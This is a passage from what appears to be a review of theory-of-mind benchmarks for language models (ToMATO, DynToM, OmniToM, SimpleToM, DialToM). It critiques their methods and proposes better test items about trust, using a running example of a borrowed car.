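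#### The model's own trust

*Do LLMs Trust the Accuser or the Accusation?* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examines the model's own trust. The study uses Werewolf, a game in which villagers try to identify the wolves hidden among them. Yang and colleagues took 1,224 messages in which one player suspected or accused another, from games that language models had played. Forty open-weight models and configurations took a villager's place and rated both players from −3 (surely a villager) to +3 (surely a wolf), then reported how the message changed their assessment.

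When a model already trusted the accuser, its suspicion of the accused rose by about the same amount whether the accuser was a villager (0.94 points) or a wolf (0.96). Larger models made better use of their distrust. When the accuser was a wolf they distrusted, the largest models became less suspicious of the accused, by 0.12 points, while the smallest still became more suspicious, by 0.30.

Yang and colleagues use "trust" to mean only the belief that a player is on the villagers' side, so their study assumes that trust reduces to belief. That works for a game with two teams. The study shows how models weigh a source against its claims, which matters for anyone who lets them act on other people's messages. But a model could be gullible and still recognize that one player trusts another. To test that, Yang and colleagues would have to ask the observer how much player three trusts player five.

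Buyl, Fettach and colleagues (2025), in *Building and Measuring Trust Between Large Language Models*, also studied models' own trust. They paired copies of the same model and encouraged one to trust the other, for example through a short friendly chat. They then measured its trust using a questionnaire, investment games and how easily the other copy could persuade it. The questionnaire answers had either little correlation with the other measures or a strongly negative one. A model's statement that it trusts someone is therefore a poor guide to how it will behave.

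#### Trust inside a model

In their 2026 paper, Debnath and colleagues compared how GPT-J, a small open model, internally represents trust and related concepts, such as competence and willingness. The concepts in Castelfranchi and Falcone's account were, on average, the closest to trust. But a model could relate these concepts the way a textbook does and still be unable to tell whether Nadia trusts Omar.

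The table sorts these studies by whose trust they concern.

| Study | What the model does | Whose trust |
|---|---|---|
| Yadav and colleagues | Chooses a description of how one speaker views the other | A person's |
| Debnath and colleagues, pilot | Describes the trust between a professor and a student | Fictional people's |
| Wang, Sun and colleagues | Applies rules to a network | That of points in a graph |
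| Yang and colleagues | Rates players before and after an accusation | Its own |
| Buyl and colleagues | Answers a questionnaire, invests money, responds to persuasion | Its own |

Only the first two test whether a model can work out someone else's trust, and neither has an answer key that settles the matter.

### Writing a better trust item

A sound item would specify who trusts whom, about what, how much, and on what evidence. The pilot's ambiguous question shows why the direction matters. Nadia's trust in Omar is separate from his trust in her, and he might even have kept quiet about the scratch because he didn't trust her to take bad news calmly.

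A test question about trust needs to be narrow enough to have one answer. "Does Nadia trust Omar to drive carefully?" and "Does she trust him to tell her when something goes wrong?" are both better than "Does she trust him?" They also separate trust in his ability from trust in his integrity.

When a test covers how much one person trusts another, a comparison is safer than a label. Readers may disagree about whether Nadia's trust is "moderate", but most could say whether it has gone up, gone down or stayed the same since she lent him the car.

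The tester can change one part of the story at a time to test whether a model uses the evidence. The table gives the answers most readers would probably choose, though the tester would have to check them with a varied group of readers.

| What happens at six | Her trust in his driving | Her trust that he will tell her |
|---|---|---|
| Omar shows Nadia the scratch and offers to pay | Lower | The same or higher |
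| He says nothing, but a neighbour tells her that he scratched it at five | Lower | Lower |
| He says nothing, and she hasn't noticed the scratch | The same | The same |
| She finds a scratch and learns that a cyclist made it after Omar had left | The same | The same |

A model that treats any damage as bad for trust will get the last row wrong. A model that judges Omar by what the reader knows will get the third row wrong, because Nadia has no reason to change her mind. The first row is the hardest to pass by tracking only whether the story is going well or badly, because the same event lowers one kind of trust and may raise the other.

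The evidence should include what Nadia does as well as what she says. If she tells Omar that of course she still trusts him but then asks for a £500 deposit, a model that uses only her words will miss that she now treats him much as Ruth does.

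## Personality, nested states and change over time

Adding trust extends the list of attributes, which are kinds of mental state such as belief or emotion. A tester can also ask about the same attributes under harder conditions. Questions about any attribute can vary along four dimensions: how deeply the state is nested inside another, whether it is mistaken, how it changes, and who shares it.

Suppose Nadia finds the scratch on Friday evening and sends Omar her sarcastic message. On Saturday a garage polishes the scratch out for free, and she stops minding, but she doesn't tell Omar. A tester can ask four questions about this one emotion.

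| Question | Answer | What makes it harder |
|---|---|---|
| How does Nadia feel on Friday? | Annoyed | – |
| How does Omar think she feels on Friday? | Annoyed | Nesting |
| How does Nadia feel on Sunday? | No longer annoyed | Change |
| How does Omar think she feels on Sunday? | Still annoyed | Nesting, change and a mistake |

The last question demands the most, but a model can get it right by accident. A model that missed the visit to the garage would also say "annoyed", so the tester should give credit only if the model also gets the third question right. In a second version, Nadia tells Omar that she has got over it, which should change only the last answer.

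### Hidden thoughts in ToMATO

Before 2025, nested questions in AI benchmarks mostly covered beliefs about beliefs. In *ToMATO*, Shinoda, Hojo and colleagues extended nesting to desires, intentions, emotions and knowledge. They had two copies of Llama 3 70B play characters in a conversation, each with its own goal and personality. Before each line, the model had to complete a phrase in brackets, such as "I feel" or "I think that he feels". A program deleted this thought before the other copy saw the line.

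Each thought was used as the correct answer to a question. First-order questions are about a character's own state, and second-order questions are about what one character thinks the other's state is. After people and GPT-4o mini checked it, the benchmark had 753 conversations and about 5,400 questions.

Hiding the characters' thoughts, goals and personalities raised the share of checked cases in which human judges found that one character misread another from 30.5% to 51%. Shinoda and colleagues collected 806 questions about such mistakes. In one, Bob thinks that Alice is relieved when she is actually frustrated. These questions extend the Sally-Anne task from mistaken beliefs about the world to mistaken beliefs about another mind.

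The table shows the percentage of questions that GPT-4o mini and people answered correctly.

| Attribute | GPT-4o mini, first-order | GPT-4o mini, second-order | GPT-4o mini, mistaken | People, first-order | People, second-order | People, mistaken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief | 76.3 | 65.2 | 60.2 | 87.5 | 87.5 | 84.4 |
| Desire | 81.9 | 75.7 | 71.8 | 93.8 | 84.4 | 78.1 |
| Intention | 80.1 | 64.9 | 47.4 | 96.9 | 93.8 | 78.1 |
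| Emotion | 77.2 | 71.9 | 72.0 | 93.8 | 81.2 | 71.9 |
| Knowledge | 73.3 | 69.6 | 58.6 | 96.9 | 87.5 | 93.8 |

On first-order questions, the model's scores for the five attributes lie within nine points of each other. Its score on intention then falls by 33 points when a character is mistaken about what the other will do, while its score on emotion falls by only five. A tester who looked only at the first column would think that intention was one of the model's strengths. (The human scores are rough, since each rests on 32 questions.)

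The pattern also appears in a stronger model, OpenAI's o3. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (Gong, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that o3 scored 13 to 14 points lower on second-order than on first-order questions about belief and intention, but only 0.3 points lower on questions about emotion. One possible reason is that a character who thinks the other is relieved will probably say something that shows it, but can keep a guess about the other's plans unspoken.

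Scores on the whole benchmark have barely moved. Gong and colleagues report 82.2% for GPT-4o and 81.7% for o3, and Chung and colleagues report 81.9% for GPT-5.6 Luna on 1,396 of the questions, compared with 87.3% for people. (Chung and colleagues' figures need some care, because they also report 81.6% for a version of GPT-3.5, a model that got 55.8% in the original study.)

Shinoda and colleagues took the wrong options from thoughts that the same character had at other moments in the same conversation, which may lower scores. This makes the right answer hard to spot by its style, but it also makes each question test timing. If Bob thinks Alice is worried when he speaks his second line and anxious when he speaks his fifth, a model may understand him well and still pick the wrong moment. Alice's real state is also not among the options, so a low score on mistaken attributions doesn't show that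 a model confused Bob's view with the truth, the error that the Sally-Anne task detects.

### Is personality a mental state?

Shinoda and colleagues gave their characters 15 combinations of the "big five" personality traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. GPT-4o mini was right about agreeable characters 79.3% of the time and about disagreeable ones 76.3% of the time. The gaps for the other traits were between one and just over three points. Shinoda and colleagues conclude that models perform poorly with diverse personalities, which is a strong conclusion for such small differences. They don't report human accuracy for each trait, and disagreeable or introverted characters may simply reveal less of what they think.

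None of these questions ask about a character's personality, with good reason, because personality traits are not mental states. *Understanding individual differences in theory of mind via representation of minds* (Conway, Catmur and Bird, 2019) distinguishes a mind, meaning a person's whole set of cognitive systems, from the mental states it produces. Traits belong to the mind, and they make some states more likely than others. For example, if Sally is very suspicious, she may guess that Anne has taken her ball and look in Anne's box first, in which case the standard answer, "the basket", would be wrong.

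Long, Cuve and colleagues (2022), in *Novel theory of mind task demonstrates representation of minds*, tested whether people use traits in this way. They filmed mock job interviews with eight volunteers, who took a personality test and privately reported their thoughts, such as how well they had performed. Fifty-five other adults watched the recordings and estimated both the traits and the thoughts. Those who judged the traits more accurately also judged the thoughts more accurately. The size and even the direction of this link depended on which trait and which thought were involved. Attention alone wouldn't explain that, though careful viewers might do better at both.

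Personality is therefore better treated as a cause of mental states than as another attribute. It still belongs in a test, as something the tester varies. Suppose Omar hands the keys back to Nadia in front of her mother and doesn't mention the scratch. If he generally avoids awkward conversations, he is probably hoping that nobody will notice. If he always owns up but hates doing so in front of others, he probably intends to ring Nadia later. A model that gives the same answer in both versions has not taken his personality into account.

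### States that change in DynToM

*Towards Dynamic Theory of Mind* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduced DynToM, the main test of how mental states change over time. GPT-4 Turbo first planned what a character would believe, feel, intend and do in each of five linked scenes, then wrote dialogue to fit these plans. The prompt required at least one belief, emotion or intention to change in every scene. Human reviewers removed implausible plans and scenes, which left 1,100 stories with 71 questions each.

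Just over a quarter of the questions are about a single scene. The rest are about whether a state changed between two scenes, what caused the change, how one state affected another, or how a state developed over all five scenes. The table compares GPT-4o, the best of the ten models tested, with ten graduate students.

| State | GPT-4o, single scene | GPT-4o, change | Students, single scene | Students, change |
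|---|---|---|---|---|
| Belief | 80.9% | 44.5% | 83.8% | 77.6% |
| Emotion | 91.7% | 45.8% | 89.5% | 78.7% |
| Intention | 87.5% | 51.9% | 79.0% | 73.8% |

GPT-4o beat the students on emotion and intention within a single scene, but scored far below them on change over time. Within a single scene, its scores differed by at most 11 points across attributes, while on every attribute it scored at least 35 points lower on change than within a single scene.

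Part of the difficulty may be the length of the text. When Xiao and colleagues extended the stories to seven scenes, GPT-4o answered only 26% of the questions about the step from the third scene to the fourth correctly. Cutting everything after the fourth scene raised this to 47%. But in the standard five-scene stories, the same cut raised accuracy by at most three percentage points, so length explains little of the gap there.

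Errors could also add up, because a question about change depends on more than one scene. If GPT-4o reads the emotion in each scene correctly 91.7% of the time, and its errors are independent, it should read both of two scenes correctly about 84% of the time (0.917²). That is still far above 45.8%, which suggests that it has trouble comparing states it has identified correctly. But Xiao and colleagues also grouped each question about change with the simpler questions it depends on. In only 13–18% of groups, GPT-4o answered all the simpler questions correctly and the question about change incorrectly. In at least half, it made errors on both kinds of question. The two results are hard to reconcile unless the groups contain many simpler questions.

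Some of the answers are also debatable. In one example, Angela is "concerned" about her friend Kevin's job in the first scene and feels "growing concern" in the second. The answer key marks this as a change of emotion, but it would also be reasonable to answer that she is concerned in both scenes.

In a later study, *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs*, Saxena, Janzen and Maaß (2026) ran part of DynToM on three small open-weight models and found that questions about change are not always harder than questions about single scenes. Qwen 2.5 7B scored 7.3 points higher on change. GPT-oss-20B scored 13% overall, about what guessing among seven or eight options would produce, so its results are little evidence about either skill. Saxena and colleagues still recommend reporting scores for reasoning about time separately. Neither study tested a leading model of late 2026,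 so the large gap found for GPT-4o may since have narrowed.

*EvolvTrip* (2025) presents a test about the beliefs, desires, intentions and emotions of characters in classic novels. Models did better on it when they received a list of each character's states and when they occurred, so part of the models' difficulty may be keeping track of those states.

### OmniToM's seven labels

*OmniToM* (Bawatneh, Sapkota and colleagues, 2026) combines attributes and dimensions in one scheme. It breaks 895 stories from ToMBench into 22,343 short statements, each either a fact in the story or something a character believes. Every statement has seven labels. The table shows these labels for Nadia's belief, at six, that her car is undamaged.

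| Label | What it records | Nadia's belief |
|---|---|---|
| Order | How deeply the belief is nested | First-order |
| Truth status | Whether the story supports it | False |
| Knowledge access | Whether one character, some or all share it | Private |
| Representation | Whether the story states or implies it | Implied |
| Content type | What it is about, such as a place or an emotion | Physical state |
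| Mental source | How she came to believe it | Memory |
| Context | Any special circumstances | Outdated, or shaped by deception |

Content type is close to a list of attributes and includes traits, so "Nadia thinks that Omar is careless" counts as a belief about a trait. Most of the other labels are dimensions. The scheme gives each belief only one context label, which is too few for the last row, where Nadia's belief is out of date and Omar may also be hiding the truth from her.

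Models listed the relevant facts and beliefs in a story and, in a separate task, labelled a list they were given. The best model labelled 86% correctly overall. Knowledge access was among the hardest labels. Models scored between 56% and 75% on it, while answering "private" every time would score 50%. Most models did worst on beliefs that some characters share and others don't. Qwen3 32B identified 8% of these, though Gemini 2.5 Pro identified 78%. If Omar tells his sister about the scratch, a model with this weakness might not infer that she should keep quiet about it in front of Nadia.

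Some of these errors may be disagreements about the labels. Under the rules, a belief can be private even when everyone saw the event it concerns, which is not obvious. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which produced the reference labels, had matched 94% of the human labels on 21 trial stories, so the references are probably sound. But its prompts included worked examples to help it apply the rules, and the tested models had none.

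The listing task supports the same conclusion without relying on those rules. On a scale where 100 is a perfect match with the reference list, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 78 for facts in the story and 53 for characters' first-order beliefs. Bawatneh and colleagues also found models that answered every multiple-choice question about a story correctly but listed an absent character as knowing what had happened, an error that an ordinary belief question would not have revealed.

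### Choosing between a dimension and an attribute

When models already do well on the plain questions, adding a dimension such as nesting or change over time reveals more than adding another attribute. GPT-4o scored so high on single scenes in DynToM that there was little room to find weaknesses, and testing another attribute at the same level might have produced one more high score. Adding an attribute reveals more when no existing question covers that mental state. For example, more deeply nested belief questions would not have uncovered GPT-5's low score on trust.

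The effect of nesting also varies by attribute, as ToMATO's results on intention and emotion show, so a tester can't measure it on one attribute and assume that it holds for the rest. But testing ten attributes in four conditions each would take 40 sets of questions, so it makes sense to start with plain questions about each attribute and add harder conditions where the scores are high.

Tests rarely need to nest mental states beyond the second order. Only 0.5% of the statements in OmniToM are third-order, and the human annotators found no clear fourth-order ones in their trial stories. On Hi-ToM, which goes up to the fourth order, Gong and colleagues found that o3's accuracy fell from 91% at the first order to 47% at the fourth, but everyday stories seldom raise fourth-order questions.

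Harder conditions also require more memory and comparison, so the tester should add a reality check covering the same days, such as asking how the amount of petrol in Nadia's car changed between Friday and Sunday.

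## From naming a mental state to predicting what follows

Most of the questions so far require a model to name a mental state, for example by answering whether Nadia knows about the scratch. Researchers call this attribution. Application means using the mental state to predict, judge or act. A model could correctly answer that Nadia doesn't know about the scratch but then wrongly predict that she will ask Omar to pay for it.

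One reason to include a mental state in a test is that it helps predict what people do, so testers need to know whether models use the states they name when making predictions. If models don't, a high score for attributing trust or emotion is a poor guide to how well they would handle a real dispute about a car.

### Where papers draw the line

*Position* (Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues, 2024) calls the ability to predict other people's behaviour "literal" theory of mind, and the ability to adapt one's own behaviour to them "functional" theory of mind. *SimpleToM* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) uses "explicit" for naming a mental state and "applied" for using it to predict or judge behaviour. DialToM (Yadav and colleagues) borrows the terms "literal" and "functional" but defines them differently.

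| Task | Riemer and colleagues | Gu and colleagues | Yadav and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Say whether Nadia knows about the scratch | literal | explicit | literal |
| Predict what Nadia will do | literal | applied | functional |
| Judge whether what Nadia did was reasonable | – | applied | – |
| Decide what to say to Nadia | functional | – | – |

The same behavior can therefore count as good "functional" theory of mind in one paper and only "literal" theory of mind in another.

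Riemer and colleagues started from a surprising result in Rock, Paper, Scissors. A model played 100 rounds against an opponent that made the same move every time. They measured regret, the number of points a player loses compared with the best possible play:

regret = sum over all rounds of (best possible reward − actual reward)

A win is worth 1 point, a tie 0 and a loss −1. Against an opponent that always plays rock, the best reply earns 1 point a round and random play earns 0 on average, so random play has a regret of about 1 per round.

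Llama 2 70B predicted its opponent's next move correctly 96.8% of the time, yet its regret was 0.97 per round, hardly better than playing at random. If it had played the best reply to its own predictions, its regret would have been 0.05. Llama 3 70B still had a regret of 0.24 even when told the opponent's actual next move, compared with 0.08 for a simple program that learned the game from scratch.

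A 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek R1 showed the opposite pattern. It played almost perfectly, with a regret of 0.07, but predicted only 63.7% of the opponent's moves when asked.

These models are old, and an opponent needs hardly any thought to play rock every time. The simple program won by keeping counts, so the game fails the requirement that nothing simpler than mind-reading can explain success. It does show that a language model can predict correctly and still not act sensibly, which the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls the "knowing-doing gap". Riemer and colleagues accept that this gap matters less when a model only gives advice and a person decides what to do.

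### SimpleToM

Gu and colleagues looked for a similar gap in everyday stories. SimpleToM has 1,147 stories of two sentences each. In one, a can of Pringles has mouldy crisps in it, and Mary picks it up in the supermarket and walks to the cashier. Each story has three questions with two options:

1. **Awareness:** Is Mary likely to be aware of the mould?
2. **Behaviour:** Will she pay for the crisps or report the mould?
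3. **Judgement:** She paid for them. Was that reasonable?

The stories avoid words like "sees" and "thinks", so the model has to infer that nobody can see into a closed can. The table shows results for five of the 21 models. Guessing would give 50%.

| Model | Awareness | Behaviour | Judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 95.6% | 49.5% | 15.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 97.9% | 67.0% | 24.9% |
| GPT-5 | 98.5% | 64.4% | 40.0% |
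| DeepSeek R1 | 97.3% | 73.8% | 65.8% |
| o1-preview | 95.6% | 84.1% | 59.5% |

Written reasoning helps a model only if it addresses the right question. In another story, Emily carries a toolbox with a venomous snake hidden inside, and a neighbour sees her carrying it. GPT-4o reasoned step by step that the neighbour would want to stay safe and would call animal control, but its reasoning left out whether the neighbour knew about the snake.

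The awareness scores are weaker evidence than they look, because Mary and every other main character are unaware of the hidden fact. A model that always answers "no" would score 100%. The correct judgement is also always "reasonable", so GPT-4o's 15.3% means that it called most of these actions unreasonable, perhaps because it judged them by their outcomes. A fairer test would pair each story with one in which the character knows the hidden fact, so that all three answers change.

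### Failing to use a state, or failing to think of it

*Mind Your Theory* (Wagner, Alon and colleagues, 2024) divides theory of mind into two steps: deciding whether a problem calls for thinking about someone's mind, and then reasoning correctly about it. Most benchmarks test only the second, because their questions make it obvious that a mind is involved. SimpleToM's behaviour question doesn't mention awareness, so a model can get it wrong at either step.

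Reminders help to separate the two. When Gu and colleagues put the awareness question and the model's own answer into the prompt, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score rose from 67.0% to 96.9% on behaviour and from 24.9% to 84.1% on judgement. Many of its earlier mistakes apparently came from not thinking about what Mary knew. With the same reminder, GPT-4o reached 82.8% on behaviour but still only 42.2% on judgement.

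In October 2026, Saxena and colleagues investigated whether models lack the ability to apply mental states or have it but fail to use it. Besides reminders, they tried putting an answered example in the prompt and briefly training the model on answered examples just before the test question. The table shows the percentage of SimpleToM's behaviour and judgement questions that three small models answered correctly.

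| Help given | Llama 3.1 8B, behaviour | Llama, judgement | GPT-oss-20B, behaviour | GPT-oss, judgement | Qwen 2.5 7B, behaviour | Qwen, judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.9 | 26.2 | 69.6 | 3.1 | 50.7 | 74.0 |
| Reminder | 63.2 | 34.0 | 74.8 | 17.6 | 62.0 | 85.4 |
| Answered example | 66.0 | 14.0 | 73.4 | 26.8 | 60.5 | 45.4 |
| Reminder and brief training | 69.7 | 33.7 | 77.3 | 18.7 | 66.4 | 86.4 |

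A reminder alone more than doubled Llama's score on predicting behaviour, which suggests that the model already had much of the ability. An answered example also helped it predict behaviour but made its judgements worse. Saxena and colleagues conclude that models can close part of the gap, and leave open whether the remaining errors reflect a missing ability.

The size of the gap also depends on the benchmark and the scoring. On OpenToM, the three models' scores for naming states and for using them differed by less than nine points. On SimpleToM, Qwen 2.5 7B got 74.0% of the judgement questions right in this study but 23.4% in the original, while Llama 3.1 8B got 26.2% in this study and 54.6% in the original. Saxena and colleagues compared the probabilities each model assigned to the wording of each option, whereas the original study asked for an answer. Because the gap can change this much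 with the scoring method, it is not a stable measure of social understanding.

### From stories to conversations

*RecToM* (2025) tests models on conversations in which one person recommends things to another. Models must infer both people's mental states, then predict which conversational strategy one of them will use next. Yadav and colleagues cite it as further evidence that models infer mental states better than they predict behaviour. But a model may predict the next strategy from the conversation without inferring anyone's mental state, since someone who has just asked about a person's tastes will often suggest something next.

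DialToM's forecasting task tries to block this route by hiding the conversation. It works as follows:

1. GPT-4o reads an excerpt and writes a profile of one speaker, with one sentence each on belief, desire, intention, emotion, knowledge and trust.
2. The correct option is what the two speakers said next.
3. GPT-4o writes three alternative continuations on the same topic, each to fit a different mental state.
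4. The tested model sees the profile and the four continuations, and picks the one that fits the profile best.

The same models that had done so well at naming states mostly did very badly here.

| Model | Counselling | Emotional support | Persuasion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 83.1% | 80.5% | 87.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 38.2% | 29.1% | 19.6% |
| GPT-5 | 14.7% | 16.3% | 16.9% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 10.3% | 11.8% | 10.3% |
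| Mistral 24B | 5.9% | 4.9% | 7.6% |

A professional counsellor answered all 20 sampled items correctly, and a second expert got 80%. Yadav and colleagues conclude that most models are very poor at reasoning from mental states to behaviour.

### Is it a reasoning deficit?

A model that can't predict behaviour from mental states should score about 25% by guessing. On the 523 forecasting items, that is about 131 right, give or take 20. GPT-5 got 84, DeepSeek V3 got 57 and Mistral 24B got 32. These scores are too low to come from random guessing, so something about the wrong options led the models to choose them.

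One of the published examples suggests what that might be. The profile describes someone who thinks giving to Save the Children is "meaningful and impactful", will donate $1 and trusts the persuader. In all four continuations, the two speakers talk warmly about the charity. In one, they say their money is going "somewhere meaningful" to an organisation that "truly makes an impact", which closely echoes the profile. In another, the donor recalls that a children's group at church used to collect coins for the charity.

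The real continuation is almost certainly the one about the church, because the donor had just said they had known of the charity since they were very young. But that remark is in the hidden conversation and nothing in the profile suggests a church, so a careful reader could reasonably choose the continuation that echoes the profile.

The human checks also suggest that many items were unclear. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, the verifiers' agreement was between 0.24 and 0.37 on the correct continuation, compared with 0.57 to 0.92 on the wrong ones. Only 34% of the counselling items passed the checks, compared with 61% of the persuasion items and 68% of the emotional-support items. Agreement on the correct answer was just 0.26 for the emotional-support items, so for that many to pass, the statistical method that combined the verifiers' votes probably overrode many of them.

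Yadav and colleagues see the low survival rate as a sign of strict quality control, and the counsellor's perfect score as proof that the remaining items have clear answers. Nobody gets 20 out of 20 by guessing, so those 20 items must contain enough information for at least one expert to answer them. But they all come from counselling, and the counsellor's result is consistent with a true score from 83% to 100%. The second expert, a co-author who answered without seeing the key, got 16 out of 20, which is consistent with a true score from about 56% to 94%. Neither expert tried the persuasion or emotional-support items.

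A counsellor may also identify the genuine continuation by its style. The genuine continuations are transcripts of speech, with hesitations like "um", while GPT-4o's alternatives are more polished. The controls don't include a version with the four continuations but no profile, which would show how much this difference reveals the answer.

### The four replies

Yadav and colleagues made the task easier by replacing the alternatives to the correct answer with passages from unrelated conversations. GPT-5's score rose to 94.9% on counselling and 91.6% on emotional support, but only to 62.0% on persuasion, where every conversation is about the same charity. They argue that the original task is hard because it removes shortcuts based on topic. The result shows that GPT-5 can follow the instructions and match a profile to a conversation, but it doesn't show whether the original alternatives are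 wrong or merely different from what the speakers said.

In another version, GPT-4o rewrote the profile to contradict the original, which made "none of the above" the correct answer. Gemini 3 Pro chose that answer 80% to 95% of the time, so it was using the profile and hadn't just memorised the answers or picked the most natural-sounding transcript.

Mistral 24B scored even higher, at 97% to 99%, although it got only about 6% of the original items right. With the original profiles it chose "none of the above" at most 1% of the time, so that option wasn't its default for items it couldn't solve. Detecting that no continuation fits a profile takes some ability to relate mental states to behaviour. The model may have scored low on the original items because it rated the wrong continuations as a better fit than the right ones.

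Yadav and colleagues gave Mistral 24B other models' written reasoning about the counselling items, with the option letters masked and the final sentences removed. Mistral's score rose from 5.9% to 60% with Gemini 3 Pro's reasoning, but only to 7% with GPT-5's. They conclude that Gemini 3 Pro has a way of reasoning that other models can follow.

But the reasoning still reveals a lot about the correct answer. In one published example, Gemini 3 Pro's reasoning quotes the phrases "putting pen to paper" and "Um, okay, so my asthma" from the correct continuation, so another model could find the answer by looking for those words. In a second example, its reasoning discusses how such datasets usually relate the profile to the correct option. GPT-5's reasoning would have helped little anyway, since it mostly led to wrong answers.

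The test with restored context is the strongest of the four replies. On a sample of 100 items, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 27.9% with the profile alone, 42.9% with the profile and a summary of the conversation, and 65.0% with the whole conversation. With the whole conversation, GPT-5 scored only 22.5% and Mistral 24B scored 15.8%, so missing context can't be the only reason for their low scores.

Gemini 2.5 Pro's improvement is a different problem for Yadav and colleagues, who say the profiles contain everything needed to identify the correct continuation. The model's score more than doubled after it read the conversation, so it had been missing something useful.

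The models may still differ in their reasoning. When Claude Opus 4.8 compared 50 pairs of reasoning traces without knowing which model wrote each, it rated Gemini 3 Pro as better than GPT-5 at checking its choice against the whole profile. Five of GPT-5's traces were about something unrelated. But DialToM's forecasting scores probably reflect both a weakness in some models and wrong options that are too good, and we can't tell from the scores how much each contributes.

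### Newer models

Google withdrew Gemini 3 Pro in March 2026 and replaced it with Gemini 3.1 Pro, so nobody can repeat the most impressive result. Yadav and colleagues report the newer model's results only for tests that included "none of the above" as an option. The model chose that option for 93% to 99% of the contradictory profiles and at most 4% of the original ones. Yadav and colleagues don't report how often it picked the correct continuation.

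Chung and colleagues report that GPT-5.6 Luna, a successor to GPT-5, answered 49.7% of 891 SimpleToM questions correctly, about the score expected from guessing. That is no sign of progress, but their scores are hard to compare with the original ones. They report that GPT-3.5 scored 55.2% on these questions, while Gu and colleagues reported 24.4% for it on the full set.

*Beyond Sally-Anne* (Rocca, Boukortt and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Google researchers, uses a game that gives a clearer picture of application in a newer model. Two copies of a model each play someone with a particular job. They see the same four words and have to choose the same one without communicating.

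In an invented example, one player is a chef, the other is a gardener, and the words are "oven", "spade", "herbs" and "time". If each knows the other's job, "herbs" is the natural choice. If only the chef knows both jobs, the chef should choose "spade", because the gardener has no reason to think of cooking. If neither knows the other's job, both should ignore their own and choose "time".

Gemini 3.1 Pro scored close to 100% in the first two situations. Most of the other 13 models scored about 20% to 30% in the second, often because the player who knew more didn't account for what the other player didn't know. In the third, even Gemini 3.1 Pro struggled unless the prompt told it to think about what the other player knew. The game has only ten sets of words, and Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote them, which may have helped it. But Rocca and colleagues traced many of the failures to mistakes about who knew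 what, which supports testing knowledge as a separate attribute.

### Removing one state at a time

None of these studies removes a single attribute from a profile and measures how much worse the predictions become. Doing so would be the most direct test of whether trust, or any other state, improves predictions.

In the closest experiment, Chung and colleagues gave Jev, a model that chooses between options instead of writing text, 400 questions about what a character would do. They then added a question about one mental state, what the character believed or knew, either with or without the answer.

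| Added to the prompt | BigToM | SimpleToM |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 92.0% | 65.0% |
| The question | 98.0% | 80.5% |
| The question and Jev's own answer | 97.5% | 88.5% |
| The question and the opposite answer | 97.0% | 75.5% |

Most of the gain came from adding the question. Jev did better with the question and the opposite answer than with nothing added. On SimpleToM, including Jev's own answer added another eight points, but so did including a fixed answer of "no". Studies that add a mental state therefore need a control that mentions the state without revealing it. The reminders in the original SimpleToM study had no such control.

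Saxena and colleagues gave models a table of each character's correct beliefs, emotions, intentions and actions in DynToM's five-scene stories. Qwen 2.5 7B's accuracy rose from 35.7% without a table to 42.2%, compared with 38.4% when the table contained the model's own guesses. The other two models gained less than three points. Because the table supplied everything together, the result doesn't show which state helped. Many of the questions also asked how states change rather than what people do.

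An experiment on trust could use DialToM's profiles, after some repairs. The same writer should produce all four continuations, so that style doesn't give the answer away, and a group of people should agree on which one fits. Each forecaster would then see one of these versions of a profile:

- all six statements
- the five statements other than trust
- all six, with an irrelevant sentence of the same length in place of the one about trust
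- only belief and desire
- belief, desire and trust

The first three versions show how much trust improves predictions when the forecaster already has everything else, and the last two show how much it improves predictions based on beliefs and desires alone. The forecasters should include people as well as models. If people predict better with the trust statement and a model does not, the statement is informative and the model is failing to use it.

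There are enough items to detect a fairly small effect. As an invented example, suppose removing trust turns 40 of a model's 523 answers from right to wrong and 15 from wrong to right, a net loss of 25 answers, or about five percentage points. If trust made no difference, the 55 changes would split about evenly, and chance would typically produce a net difference of only about √55 ≈ 7.

The profiles also need to differ in trust. The published ones all describe a trusting speaker, so removing the statement about trust would change little. A tester could fix this by writing pairs of profiles that differ only in trust. For example, Omar asks to borrow the car again, and Nadia knows that he hid the scratch, is still annoyed and wants to stay friends. In one version she trusts him to tell her if anything goes wrong, and in the other she doesn't. The forecaster has to predict whether she will inspect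 the car when he brings it back.

The two profiles differ only in the trust statement, so removing it will make predictions worse. Testers can use such pairs to check whether a model uses trust, but they need natural conversations to measure how often trust adds information that the other statements lack.

The tester should then replace "I trust Omar to tell me" with detailed beliefs, such as "I believe that Omar is willing to admit to an accident because he cares about our friendship". If forecasters predict equally well from either, trust may be a convenient summary of those beliefs. If they predict better from the trust statement, it contains information that the detailed beliefs lack.
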